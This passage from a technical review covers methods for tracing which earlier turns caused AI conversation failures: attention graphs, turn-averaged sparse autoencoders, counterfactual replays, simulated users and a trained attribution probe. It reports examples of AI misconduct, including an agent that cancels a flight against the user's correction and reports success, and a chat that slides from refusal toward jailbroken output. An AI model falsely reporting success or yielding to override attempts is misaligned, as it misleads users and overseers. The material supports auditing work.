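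The choice of base method matters a lot. Tang and colleagues tried a method that compares only the wording of sentences, without using a model's internals. Recursion raised its source recall on TauBench from 39.8 to 76.5 percent, but its edge F1 reached only 14.7. Repeating the search is apparently enough to find many of the sources, but finding the right path to them takes a better scorer. The deletion method ContextCite came close to attention on ConFETTI, with an edge F1 of 65 to 67 against 66 to 73, but each of its scoring runs needs 64 passes through the model. AttnTrace, which repeatedly samples parts of the context and measures attention on them, was much weaker. For one model on TauBench, recursion raised AttnTrace's source recall only from 28 to 38 percent.

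The number of steps to a source and its distance back in the text probably both affect whether a single pass finds it. Sources that are more steps away also tend to be further back, and models tend to use distant text less well, so the two effects have to be separated. On ConFETTI, for sources within four turns of the span, a single pass found 65 percent of those one step away and 30 percent of those two or three steps away. For sources one step away, the figure fell from 65 to 32 percent as the distance grew to ten turns or more. Tang and colleagues consider distance much the smaller influence, but they base this on the very few sources that are at least four steps away and within four turns. The recursive trace found at least 87 percent of the ConFETTI sources at every combination of steps and distance.

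### Who drew the reference graphs

All of these scores measure agreement with graphs that language models produced. GPT-5.4 chose the spans. Then GPT-5.4 and three newer GPT models each drew a graph for every span, and Tang and colleagues selected among these graphs mainly by majority vote. On 44 spans, no two of the newer models agreed, and a person chose among the candidate graphs.

In the quality checks, three of the researchers examined 100 of GPT-5.4's graphs and judged 95 percent of them correct or nearly correct. A program found formal defects, such as an arrow to a later turn, in 18.9 percent of GPT-5.4's graphs and in none of the graphs in the final set. The three newer models agreed closely with one another, but they worked from the same instructions and may well make the same mistakes.

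For failures like the one in the tablets conversation, the instructions are a bigger problem. The annotating models had to include an earlier turn if it supplied a value that the later turn used or if it chose between options, and leave out a turn that only stated a general goal. These rules suit a booking number or a refund amount, and the spans also favour such specific facts. But A5 would probably get no arrow to the sympathetic remark in A2, although that remark is one of the four suspected causes. A good score on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the trace can find the influence of a tone or an attitude.

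Rewording makes tracing even harder. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing evidence in AI agents, lists tracing content that an agent has paraphrased, summarised or stored in memory as an open problem. Tang and colleagues also limit their claims to conversations with tools, because nearly all the long chains in their benchmark pass through tool calls, and they have not tested the method on ordinary dialogue.

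### Reading a transcript with another model

Attention-based methods need access to a model's weights, which companies usually keep private. For example, GPT-4.1 wrote the assistant's turns in TauBench, so Tang and colleagues ran its transcripts through smaller open models. The attention weights then describe how the smaller model uses the earlier text to predict the reply, which may differ from how GPT-4.1 used it.

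To see how much this matters, the researchers had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B write new assistant turns, keeping the user messages and tool results as recorded. They scored only spans for which the model had written every assistant turn on the path to the sources. The recursive trace still outperformed a single pass, with an edge F1 of 83.0 versus 52.5 for Llama on ConFETTI. These scores are higher than those on the original transcripts, but the scored spans also have shorter chains, so it is unclear whether a model traces its own writing better.

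The result of a smaller check is more worrying for auditors. On 36 turns that Llama had written itself, attention computed from the finished transcript matched the attention at the time of writing almost exactly. When the researchers left out the system prompt, the three highest-ranked turns stayed the same in only one of the 36 cases. An outside auditor often can't see the system prompt, and without it even the right model may produce the wrong graph.

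Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, rely entirely on small reading models, and they let the auditor's question guide the trace. When an agent cancels a flight, for instance, asking which policy allowed it should lead to the policy and the customer's confirmation. Asking where the booking number came from should lead to the customer's request. Their program describes an alternative action that lacks the detail in question, and computes how sensitive the reading model's preference for the real action is to each token. It then scores token i as

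w_i = a_i · exp(R_i / τ)

where a_i is the sensitivity, R_i is the token's similarity to the question, and τ controls how much that similarity counts. A system that combines three small models identified the right source for 64.5 percent of 1,041 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which simply read the transcript and answered, managed 60.4 percent.

Liu and colleagues also report that some reading models identified the sources more accurately than the model that had taken the action did. If the scores measured what the acting model used, that model should have an advantage. More likely, the method reconstructs where the information in a reply could have come from, which a good reader can often work out from the text. The benchmark measures this kind of reconstruction, because its reference answers also come from reading the text. Such a trace can locate the origin of a wrong booking number, but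 Liu and colleagues write that the chains do not establish causal mechanisms inside the acting model.

### Averaging the model's internal state over a turn

An arrow from A5 to A3 doesn't show what about A3 mattered. It might be the topic of tablets, the confident tone, or the mistaken conclusion. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for such properties in the model's internal state.

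At each token and each layer, a language model holds a list of numbers called an activation, x. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild x from a few items in a large dictionary of patterns, called features. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the standard form:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The first line computes how strongly each feature is active. The matrix W_enc and the list b_enc are learned, and σ is a nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative values to zero. The second line adds up the active features to produce x̂, a reconstruction of x. Training brings x̂ close to x while keeping most entries of f(x) at zero. Der and colleagues used dictionaries of 32,768 features with about 128 active at a time, and had the language model Claude name each feature from the texts that activated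 it most.

A standard autoencoder does this separately for every token, and many of its features respond to particular words or punctuation. Der and colleagues first average the activations over all the tokens in a turn T, where |T| is the number of tokens:

x̄ = (1/|T|) · Σ_{t∈T} x_t

They then train the autoencoder to rebuild x̄. Suppose that in a 100-token reply, a pattern for one rare word appears at a single token with strength 5, and a pattern for a confident tone appears at every token with strength 1. After averaging, the word has strength 0.05 and the tone still has strength 1, so an autoencoder with room for only a few features will keep the tone.

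One test reply claimed that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95, when it is 88. The turn-averaged features included one for confidently stating incorrect mathematical facts, while the token-level features covered only digits and arithmetic. Across 2,000 turns, a language model acting as judge found that the turn-averaged features gave the fuller description in 87.9 percent of comparisons. They were worse at identifying a particular text. Using only the turn-averaged features, the judge matched a turn to its summary among ten candidates 73.9 percent of the time, compared with 95.0 percent for the best token-level version.

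Averaging also makes it practical to draw an attribution graph of a whole conversation. In such a graph each node is an active feature at one layer, and each arrow estimates how much one feature raises or lowers another. With T turns, N tokens, L layers and k active features, a turn-level graph has about T × L × k nodes and a token-level graph has N × L × k. For ten turns, 250 tokens, four layers and 128 features, that is 5,120 nodes against 128,000. The weight of an arrow from feature A to feature B is

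W(A→B) = a_A · (1/|T_A|) · Σ_t (d_A · g_t)

Here a_A is the activation of A, T_A is the turn A belongs to, and d_A is A's direction in the model's internal space. The gradient g_t measures how fast B's input changes with the model's state at token t.

### From refusal to repetition in 14 turns

Der and colleagues drew a graph for a 14-turn conversation from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chats with language models. The assistant refused at first, gradually began to comply, and ended up producing repetitive, meaningless text. The graph shows how Qwen2.5-7B processed the transcript, but a different model wrote the replies, so it is only indirect evidence of why they broke down. Automatic pruning cut the graph from 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million arrows to about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 arrows. The researchers then picked out a small part by hand, working back from the last output. A feature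 for repetitive text led back to one for attempts to override safety rules, and from there to features in earlier turns for nuclear weapons and for standard safety disclaimers. When they traced token-level features the same way, the path led to chemical names and to JSON, a data format, but these did not explain the breakdown.

The comparison favours turn-level features, but it covers only one conversation, and the researchers chose which nodes to show. The path also begins at the repetitive text, whereas most auditors would place the failure at an earlier turn, where the model first complied. The published path does not explain that turn.

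To check the arrows more generally, the researchers tested the 40 strongest in each of 300 graphs. They made a small change to the feature at one end of the arrow throughout one turn and measured the effect on the feature at the other end. The direction of the effect matched the arrow almost every time. The size matched less closely than it did for token-level features, and the match got worse as conversations grew from two to six turns. These results give reasonable support for strong arrows in short conversations, but weaker support for a path through 14 turns.

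In another test, the system prompt contained twelve paragraphs of instructions, and each of eight questions concerned one of them. Each question raised the relevant paragraph's share of the attribution only slightly compared with a neutral question. For example, a multiplication question raised the mathematics paragraph's share from 6.2 to 7.0 percent. An auditor without the neutral question for comparison could easily miss such a change.

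### Origins and causes

A correct graph can still leave out what made a reply wrong. In one conversation from Tang and colleagues' benchmark, a user asks the assistant to cancel a flight and a hotel, then says to cancel only the hotel. The assistant cancels the flight anyway and reports success. The graph of that report correctly leads back to the user's first message. It omits the correction because the assistant didn't use it, but the reply would have been fine without the correction.

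The results for false statements follow the same pattern. With averaged attention, recursion raised the F1 score for finding the source of the false content from 0.16 to 0.66. The score for finding the evidence the assistant should have used stayed just below 0.3, no better than with a single pass.

There is a similar gap in the tablets conversation, where A4 includes a warning and A5 doesn't. Both replies discuss stopping the tablets, and both may depend on A3 and U3. If their graphs look alike, comparing them won't show why only A4 has a warning. An arrow from A5 to A3 also doesn't show whether changing A3 would have prevented the failure, since the request for a plan in U5 might have caused it by itself. Changing features inside the model comes closer to answering this, but Der and colleagues measured the effect on other features and did not generate new replies.

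## Replaying a conversation with one turn changed

A developer who wants to know whether a different A3 would have prevented the plan without a warning can change A3 and run the conversation again. A replay treats the recorded conversation as an experiment:

1. Choose a turn and keep everything before it as recorded.
2. Replace the turn with neutral text, such as "Acknowledged."
3. Send the user's later messages as recorded, one at a time, and have the same model write a new reply to each.
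4. Check whether the failure still occurs. Then repeat the procedure, because the model samples its words and may answer differently next time.

The developer also needs replays with nothing replaced, since the original failure may have been bad luck. If f_0 is the share of unchanged replays that fail, and f_t is the share that fail with turn t replaced, the effect of turn t is

E_t = f_0 − f_t

A turn is influential if replacing it makes the failure more or less frequent. E_t measures this change. Unlike a saliency score, it counts any plan without a warning as the same failure, however the model words it.

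### Invented counts for the tablets conversation

Suppose a developer replays the tablets conversation 20 times in each of five versions. The counts below are invented. In every version the model regenerates A3, A4 and A5, except where the developer has replaced one of them, so all the versions in the table can be compared with one baseline.

| Version | Failures in 20 replays | Failure rate | Effect |
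|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing replaced | 16 | 0.80 | |
| A2 replaced | 15 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| A3 replaced | 9 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| A2 and A3 replaced | 2 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| U5 replaced | 0 | 0.00 | 0.80 |

With a neutral A3 in place of the claim that the tablets are causing the tiredness, the failure rate falls from 80 to 45 percent. Replacing A2 alone hardly matters. But replacing both has an effect of 0.70, although the separate effects add up to only 0.40. The joint effect beyond their sum is

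0.70 − (0.05 + 0.35) = 0.30

The extra 0.30 arises because A2 matters mainly when A3 is neutral. Replacing A2 lowers the failure rate by only 0.05 if the model writes its own A3, but by 0.35, from 0.45 to 0.10, if A3 is neutral. Perhaps either the sympathy in A2 or the verdict in A3 is often enough by itself to make stopping the tablets look reasonable. A developer who tested only one turn at a time would dismiss A2, fix A3, and still see nine failures in 20.

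Twenty replays are too few to be sure of this. By a standard approximation, the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of A3 runs from 0.07 to 0.63. The interval for the extra joint effect is wider because that estimate combines four uncertain rates. It runs from −0.06 to 0.66, which includes zero. Narrowing it to 0.15 on either side of the estimate would take about 120 replays of each of the four versions.

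Changing U5 has the largest effect in the table but explains the least, because the model has no reason to write a plan if the user never asks for one. Almost any bad reply would disappear if the request for it were removed. The developer wants to know why the model left the warning out of its plan. A more informative test is to send U5 at the start of a new conversation, with just enough detail to identify the tablets. If the model then includes a warning, something in the earlier turns led it to leave the warning out of the original reply.

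A turn can also be influential without being to blame. U5 is a question that the assistant could have answered safely, and U3, which might well be influential too, is an honest report of feeling better. Blame depends on what each party should have done, which a failure rate doesn't measure.

These versions don't test one of the suspected causes, which is that the model dropped the warning because it had just given one in A4. To test that, the developer would also have to replace A4.

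### Replacing the assistant's earlier replies

Li and colleagues ran replays of this kind on a large scale, using conversations from the piece-by-piece test. They tested five models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B) on the same six task families as the original test. They changed only the assistant's messages, which separates two causes that the original experiment did not separate.

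They first replaced every assistant reply except the last with "Acknowledged." and had the model write the last one again. Over 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1, with each combination of model and task counting equally. The gain of 0.027 has a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.013 to 0.041. The five models had lost 0.186 on average when the instruction came in pieces, so removing their earlier replies recovered only about a seventh of the loss.

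The results behind that average varied widely by task and model. The gain was 0.223 for software commands, but Python tasks lost 0.133, probably because the earlier replies contained drafts that the model could build on. DeepSeek lost 0.149 overall, while the other four models gained. On the tasks with right or wrong answers, 303 of 595 failures became successes and 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. A developer who deleted all earlier replies as a precaution would therefore fix some conversations and break others. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* reports a similar partial recovery in multi-turn mathematics after removing the assistant's side of the history.

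"Acknowledged." is also much shorter than most replies, so the gain might have come from a shorter transcript. To check, Li and colleagues took 264 of the conversations and repeated the word until each replacement was as long as the original reply. The short version raised scores by 0.069 and the long version by 0.068. This is good evidence that length doesn't explain the gain, although one word repeated many times is unusual text that a model may easily ignore. The conversations were also fairly short, so the result may not apply to chats with hundreds of messages.

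### Replacing one reply at a time

To find out which replies mattered, Li and colleagues turned to conversations in which the model had done clearly worse than with the full instruction. They found 977 and selected 237 by a fixed rule before seeing any results. In each conversation they replaced one earlier reply, sent the remaining user messages as recorded, and let the model write all the later replies again. They then did the same for the next reply. For reply j in conversation i, the effect is the change in the final score:

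Δ_ij = S_ij(replaced) − S_i(original)

They averaged these effects within each conversation and then across conversations, so that long conversations would not dominate:

Δ = (1/n) · Σ_i [ (1/k_i) · Σ_j Δ_ij ]

Here n is the number of conversations and k_i is the number of replies tested in conversation i. The average effect was 0.148. In 151 of the 237 conversations (63.7 percent), at least one replacement improved the score, and in 100 of those 151, more than one did. Averaged in the same way, however, replacing the reply made no difference at 57.6 percent of positions, improved the score at 31.5 percent, and lowered it at 10.8 percent.

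A reply's position barely predicted its effect. The effect had a correlation of −0.139 with how far into the conversation the reply came and −0.005 with the reply's distance from the last user message. An auditor who reads only the last few replies before a failure could easily miss the ones that contributed most to it.

The figure of 63.7 percent may be too high because of how the researchers chose the conversations. On tasks with right or wrong answers, every selected conversation had failed, so a replacement could not lower its score and any random change would look like an improvement. The researchers compared each result with the original score, whereas f_0 in the tablets example comes from fresh replays of the unchanged conversation. Each conversation also had about six replies to test. If a failed conversation had a 10 percent chance of succeeding on any rerun, at least one of six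 independent reruns would succeed 47 percent of the time (1 − 0.9⁶), even if no replacement helped. This problem affects the gain of 0.027 less because that figure includes conversations that had originally succeeded.

To estimate the random variation, Li and colleagues took the replacement with the largest effect in each of 60 conversations and ran it twice more. All three runs agreed on whether the replacement helped, hurt or changed nothing in 43 of the 60 conversations (71.7 percent), and 146 of the 180 pairs of runs agreed (81.1 percent). The runs differed this much even at temperature zero. A single replay is therefore weak evidence about any one conversation, even when averages over hundreds of conversations are fairly stable.

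Li and colleagues also looked for signs of these effects in Qwen3-14B's activations. They compared activations with and without the changed reply at the end of each later user message, where the wording is the same in both cases. They measured the difference as one minus the cosine similarity, which is zero when two activation vectors point in the same direction. Within the same conversation, helpful replacements changed the activations slightly but consistently more than replacements with no effect did (a difference of 0.00337 over 193 matched pairs). The difference reversed when they pooled all the tasks without matching, because the tasks themselves differ.

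They then put the original activation back at one layer to see whether the benefit of the replacement would disappear. On the table-captioning task, one set of conversations gave some evidence that it did, but a second set was inconclusive. The model's attention to a reply did not indicate whether the reply mattered, so an attention map would have been little help in choosing which reply to replace.

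### When the recorded messages stop fitting

A replay with recorded messages assumes that the user would have written the same messages after a different reply. If A3 had advised calling a pharmacist, the user might have done so and never asked how people stop taking the tablets. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the effects they report hold only for the recorded user messages. This limitation matters less in their tests, where the user mostly supplies facts about a task, than in the tablets conversation, where the user reacts to what the assistant says.

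When one turn is changed, the user's short recorded answers are the first to stop making sense. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) points out that a recorded "yes" or "that one" can become incoherent when the agent asks a different question. Recorded tool results have the same problem, since a search result fits only if the model makes the same search. When Tang and colleagues had models rewrite recorded conversations, they generated up to eight versions of each tool call and kept the first that matched the original. In 16 to 20 percent of assistant turns, they also had to tell the model what type of turn to write. This steering keeps the transcript coherent, but it also keeps the conversation on its original path, so a developer can't use it to learn whether that path would have changed.

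The choice of neutral text can also affect the result. After U3, in which the user reports feeling better without the tablets, "Acknowledged." might read as approval. Subramanian and colleagues replaced whole user turns with messages such as a request to summarize the conversation so far. Such a request may bring back the content the experiment is meant to remove. A simple precaution is to try several neutral texts and see whether the effect persists.

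Replacing a turn with neutral text also helps with only one of the questions a developer might have. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) distinguishes this from correcting an error in the history, adding an error, and keeping the words but changing who appears to have said them. Correcting A3 would show what a better reply could have achieved. Moving the claim about the tablets from A3 to a user turn would show whether it mattered that the assistant had made it. The paper describes an experiment on mathematics and logic problems in which models were 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to correct a wrong claim explicitly when it no longer appeared as their own thought.

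When turns interact, a developer has to test them in combination, and the number of replays grows quickly. The tablets conversation has nine turns before A5, which make 36 pairs and 84 triples. Testing all of these and the nine single turns 20 times each would take 2,580 replays. A conversation with 40 earlier turns has 780 pairs and 9,880 triples. A developer can limit testing to the turns that a saliency map or dependence graph points to, but this shortlist may leave out a turn like A2, whose effect is hidden until another turn changes. A developer can also shortlist user turns with the purpose-trained model of Subramanian and colleagues.

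Replays can also be shorter. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) keeps an agent's run fixed up to one decision, edits what the model can see, and samples only that decision. This takes less compute than rerunning the whole task, and the result is easier to interpret because later events may differ for reasons unrelated to the edit. However, this method cannot show an influence that takes several turns to appear.

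### Simulated users

Another way to deal with recorded messages that no longer fit is to have a second language model play the user and respond to whatever the assistant says in the new version of the conversation. For the tablets conversation, a developer would describe to this model the user's condition, their complaint about the doctor and what they hope to achieve, then have it write the user's messages after the changed turn.

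*SWE-WhatIf* (2026) simulates the particular person behind a recorded coding session. It tests these simulators by comparing their replies with the real user's at each point in the recording. It also replays each session with an agent that repeats the actions the user objected to and with an agent that avoids them. This second test is more relevant to replay, because a simulator that makes the same complaint to both agents is repeating the recording instead of responding to what the agent did.

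Simulated users differ from real ones in ways that can change the outcome. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on 165 customer-service tasks. The simulators were too cooperative and too alike, and seldom showed realistic frustration or ambiguity. Agents succeeded more often with them than with people. In the tablets conversation, a simulator like this might accept a cautious A3 that the real user would have argued with, and the developer would then overestimate how much a better A3 could help.

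*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with human participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones. They were worst at standing in for speakers of African American and Indian English. Agents also failed in different ways with simulated users than with real ones, which is the most serious finding for anyone trying to explain a failure that has already happened.

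These failures also depend on the order in which things come up. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a person setting up a voice assistant who accepted a Colombian voice, ran into problems with it, and then asked for a Mexican one. The simulated user asked for the Mexican voice straight away, so the replay skipped the part of the conversation where things had gone wrong. According to *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), real users revealed 56 percent of what they wanted in their first message, while general-purpose models playing the user revealed much more. Most models trained specifically to play users instead sent too many messages that did nothing to advance the task, between 18.6 and 50.5 percent, compared with 6.9 percent for real users.

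Simulators can do well when their job is narrow. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) reports a manual check of 2,345 simulated messages from conversations in which the user gives information piece by piece. Of the messages meant to deliver a piece of information, 98.6 percent did so, and every message suited the reply before it, which a recorded message may not do once an earlier turn has changed. But a simulated message that suits the conversation may still be one the real user would never have written.

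A developer who uses a simulated user should use the same one for the unchanged version, so that some of its habits, though not all, cancel out in the comparison. In *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), an assistant scored lower with UserLM-8b, a model trained to write the user's side, than with GPT-4o in the same role. An effect of A3 that appears with two simulators and also with the recorded messages would be fairly convincing. If it appears with only one simulator, the developer should read what that simulator wrote before changing anything.

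### Replaying software agents

Replay is most developed for software agents, which use tools for long tasks such as fixing a program. The user often gives one instruction and then waits, so recorded user messages are rarely a problem. But the developer has to restore the files, web pages and programs the agent was using.

In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied teams of agents in which one agent plans and instructs the others. A language model reads the log of a failed run and suggests where it went wrong. Their program edits the plan or an instruction at that point, restores the saved state, and runs the rest three times. On web research tasks, 17.6 percent of these reruns succeeded on the harder sets and 27.5 percent on an easier one. On mathematics problems, 49.0 percent succeeded.

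Between 29 and 67 percent of the suggested explanations for the web tasks remained inconclusive, often because the agents did not carry out the edited instruction. For example, one edited instruction was to jump to the bottom of an article, but the web-browsing agent could scroll only one page at a time. Ma and colleagues separate these cases from those in which the agents followed the edit and still failed. The same distinction would be useful for conversations. If A3 is neutral but the new A4 blames the tablets anyway, the replay has not tested what happens without that claim.

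*DoVer* also casts doubt on the idea that a failure has a single cause. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 failed runs in which human annotators had marked one decisive step, and judged the label uncertain in 14. Many runs contained several attempts at the task, each with its own mistake, and correcting any one of them might have been enough. For comparison, the researchers tried two methods in which a model criticises and revises its answer at the end of a run, and neither rescued any of 26 failed runs. Restarting from the same saved point without an edit would have been a more informative comparison, because some failed runs succeed on a second try.

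In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) have a language model write three corrected versions of each step. A step gets a responsibility score of 1 if any of the three leads to success, and 0 otherwise. The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7 percent. A successful correction shows that a step is a good place for a fix, but it is weaker evidence about causes, because an agent can recover at a step that did not cause the failure. For tasks that needed web searches, a language model predicted the outcome in place of running the remaining steps. The model that wrote the corrections could also refer to the right answer, although it was instructed not to use it directly. Without the answer, the repair rate on SealQA Hard fell by 21 percentage points, from 21.9 percent.

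An alternative to a neutral replacement is to have the same model redraw its decision at one step, from the same history, and then continue to the end, as Shah (2026) does in *Causal Agent Replay*. This avoids inventing a replacement, but the later steps also change, and any of them may prevent the failure. For instance, redrawing A1 in the tablets conversation would also produce a new A3, so A1 might look influential for that reason alone. Shah picks the latest step at which redrawing still has an effect clearly different from zero, after which the outcome is more or less settled.

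For steps that interact, Shah uses Shapley values, which average a step's effect over combinations of the other steps. With the invented counts for A2 and A3 alone, A2 would get 0.20 (the average of 0.05 and 0.35) and A3 would get 0.50. These values add up to 0.70 but don't show the interaction, so a report should also give the separate and joint failure rates. Shah tested the method only on small artificial models with known causes. In one model, failure required two steps to go wrong together. The method assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to those steps and about zero to a third, irrelevant step.

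The diagnosis can depend on how much of the run is regenerated. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) examined systems that answer a question through a chain of searches, with a fault planted in the second search. Repairing a single search located the fault in 59 percent of 51 failures, while regenerating everything after that search located it in 14 percent.

The most thorough measurements come from Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. They restarted coding agents from many points in their own failed runs, changing nothing, and counted how often the agents went on to succeed. If V(h_t) is the chance of success from the history up to step t, the loss at that step is

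Δ_t = V(h_(t−1)) − V(h_t)

In a failed run, these losses add up to the agent's initial chance of success. The researchers compared them with the steps that four language models had marked as the first mistake after reading the transcripts. They measured the loss directly at 95 of the marked steps, and at 64 of those the chance of success did not fall. Only 7 of 162 labels were on the step with the largest loss. Having a language model read a transcript appears to be a poor substitute for running the agent again.

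The researchers needed 331 restarts per failed run on average and could reconstruct only 74 percent of the runs they tried. The approach would also suit conversations. A developer could restart the tablets conversation after each of A1, A2, A3 and A4, with no neutral text, and see where the failure rate jumps. The later user messages would still have to come from the record or a simulator.

All of these methods assume that the restored state matches the original, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that it may not. They saved the state of a simulated task environment at 24 points and restored each one several times. In one experiment, the restored copies always matched one another but differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when the tools failed 5 percent of the time, and at 20 when the tools failed 20 percent of the time. The saved state left out the current position in the sequence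 of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original. The final task result was the same in every case, so checking only outcomes would have missed the problem.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who draws conclusions from a replay should report how closely an unedited replay matches the original run. They write that none of the earlier methods they reviewed, including *DoVer*, *CausalFlow* and *Causal Agent Replay*, does this. For a chat assistant without tools, the transcript and the system prompt make up most of the state, and the natural figure to report is f_0, the failure rate of the unchanged conversation. An auditor may replay the conversation months later, when the company may have updated the model. If the unchanged conversation fails in one of 20 replays, the auditor can't tell whether the original failure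 was rare or the model has changed since.

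## Predicting the influential turns, and checking the prediction

A thorough test of the tablets conversation could take 2,580 replays, which is too many for a company with thousands of failures to explain. The company could instead run replays once, on a large collection of conversations, and train a small model to predict the results from the text alone. Subramanian and colleagues did this for conversations in which a user leads an assistant toward an unsafe reply. They call the collection MTAG-Bench and the trained model MTAG-Probe. MTAG-Probe is the purpose-trained model that ranked turns better than the gradient methods did.

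Pakhomov and Nijkamp accept such a shortcut only if someone has first tested the predictor on a representative set of failures whose causes were confirmed by experiment.

### Labels from replays

MTAG-Bench contains 4,167 conversations. Its core is 1,217 pairs, each made up of a conversation in which the user pursues an unsafe aim and a safe version with the same scenario but a harmless goal. A safe version of the tablets conversation might be the same up to U3 and then have the user ask how to describe the tiredness to a pharmacist. The two versions share much of their vocabulary, so a model can't easily separate them by topic. Another 1,146 conversations are used only to help train the probe to detect unsafe conversations, and 587 harmless ones on sensitive subjects serve as a stress test.

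In one part of the collection, a language model plays the user and adapts each message to Llama-3-8B's last reply. In the other, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models write all the user's messages in advance, and Qwen2.5-32B replies to them.

The labels come from three steps:

1. A judge, which is another language model, scores how unsafe each reply is on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers find the first clearly unsafe one.
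2. They pick a few user turns near that reply, along with earlier ones that may have contributed.
3. They replay the conversation with neutral text in place of one of these turns and compute Δ, the drop in the unsafe score.

A turn with Δ of 0.40 or more counts as strong evidence. One with Δ from 0.25 up to 0.40 counts as weak evidence and gets less weight in training. Some replacements that move the score by less than 0.15 in either direction serve as examples of irrelevant text. The researchers also label passages shorter than a turn by replacing only the passage.

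In these replays, the assistant always picks its most probable words, and the researchers discard any trial in which replaying the unedited conversation does not reproduce it exactly. This is close to the check that Pakhomov and Nijkamp found missing elsewhere. The drawback is that each label describes only one path the conversation could take, while the effect E_t in the previous section averages over many replays. A turn can matter in most of those replays without mattering in this one.

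Replacing one item at a time also misses some causes. In 579 of the 1,217 unsafe conversations, replacing any single passage did not lower the score enough to count as strong evidence. These would include any conversation in which either of two passages could cause the failure on its own. Others may never have been failures. In the test set, two human annotators both judged the outcome at least partly unsafe in 84.2 percent of conversations with strong evidence, but in only 41.9 percent of those without it.

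### From tokens to turns to the conversation

MTAG-Probe reads a conversation at three levels. A language model called ModernBERT first converts each token i of turn t into a list of numbers, h_(t,i). The probe combines the lists for a turn into one by a weighted average, with weights it has learned:

z_t = Σ_i w_(t,i) · h_(t,i)

At this point each turn's list reflects only that turn. A small network then processes all the turns together, with information about who wrote each one and where it comes in the conversation:

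(c_1, …, c_T) = Transformer(z_1, …, z_T)

The list c_t describes turn t in the context of the other turns. The probe uses all the c_t to predict whether the conversation is unsafe, c_t to predict whether turn t is evidence, and h_(t,i) and c_t together to predict whether token i is evidence. The same words can therefore score differently in two conversations. The probe trains only on detecting unsafe conversations for the first five passes through the data, then on all three tasks together.

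The full model has 397 million parameters, about a twentieth as many as Llama-3-8B, and generates no text, so running it on a transcript should take much less compute than a single replay.

### Asking a language model to explain the failure

The obvious alternative is to ask a language model which turns led to the unsafe reply, so Subramanian and colleagues asked both the model that wrote the reply and the judge model used to build the labels. They compared the answers on 250 test conversations, 100 of which had at least one user turn labelled as evidence. Turn F1 combines precision and recall as edge F1 did for dependence graphs. False attribution is the share of conversations without labelled evidence in which a method marks a turn. The last column gives the same rate for the 587 harmless conversations on sensitive subjects.

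| Method (all figures in %) | Turn F1 | Relevant turn ranked first | False attribution | False attribution, stress test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTAG-Probe | 63.6 | 85.0 | 28.7 | 42.2 |
| Model that wrote the reply | 35.6 | 59.0 | 99.3 | 93.9 |
| Judge model | 39.5 | 83.0 | 94.7 | 81.6 |

The two language models marked something in almost every conversation, whether or not there was anything to find, so a mark from the judge is not a sign that anything went wrong. But the judge's first choice was right nearly as often as the probe's, so an auditor who already knows that a conversation failed could reasonably use a judge model to decide where to start reading.

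The comparison favours the probe because the probe was trained on labels made by the same procedure as the test labels, and because its competitors are small by current standards, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. A frontier model might mark fewer harmless conversations.

The false attribution rate may also count some correct attributions as false. Of the 354 test conversations with usable turn labels, 237 have no turn labelled as evidence. Only 182 test conversations are safe versions, so at least 55 of the 237 are labelled unsafe but had no single replacement that made enough difference. Marking a turn in one of those may be correct. The stress test avoids this problem because all its conversations are harmless, and the probe still marked a turn in 42.2 percent of them. The list of risky words, which did poorly at finding the influential turns, marked a turn in 37.1 percent.

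### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Agreement with labels is one way to check an explanation. Another is to edit the text according to the explanation and see what happens. Researchers commonly use two measures for this. Let m(x) be the probability that a model gives to its original verdict on a text x, and let r be the part of x that the explanation marks. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

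sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the real evidence should weaken the verdict. Sufficiency, despite its name, should be low, because the evidence alone should support the verdict about as well as the whole text does.

The two measures work best together, as the tablets conversation shows. If m is the chance that A5 lacks a warning, it might be 0.8 with A2 and A3 as written and 0.1 with both replaced. An explanation that marks only A3 would then get very different scores depending on how A2 and A3 interact.

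| Explanation | How the replies interact | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3 only | Both needed | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| A3 only | Either enough | 0 | 0 |
| A2 and A3 | Both needed | 0.7 | 0 |
| A2 and A3 | Either enough | 0.7 | 0 |

An incomplete explanation could pass if only one of the measures were used. A3 alone scores well on comprehensiveness when both replies are needed, and on sufficiency when either is enough. Only the explanation that includes both replies scores well on both measures in both cases.

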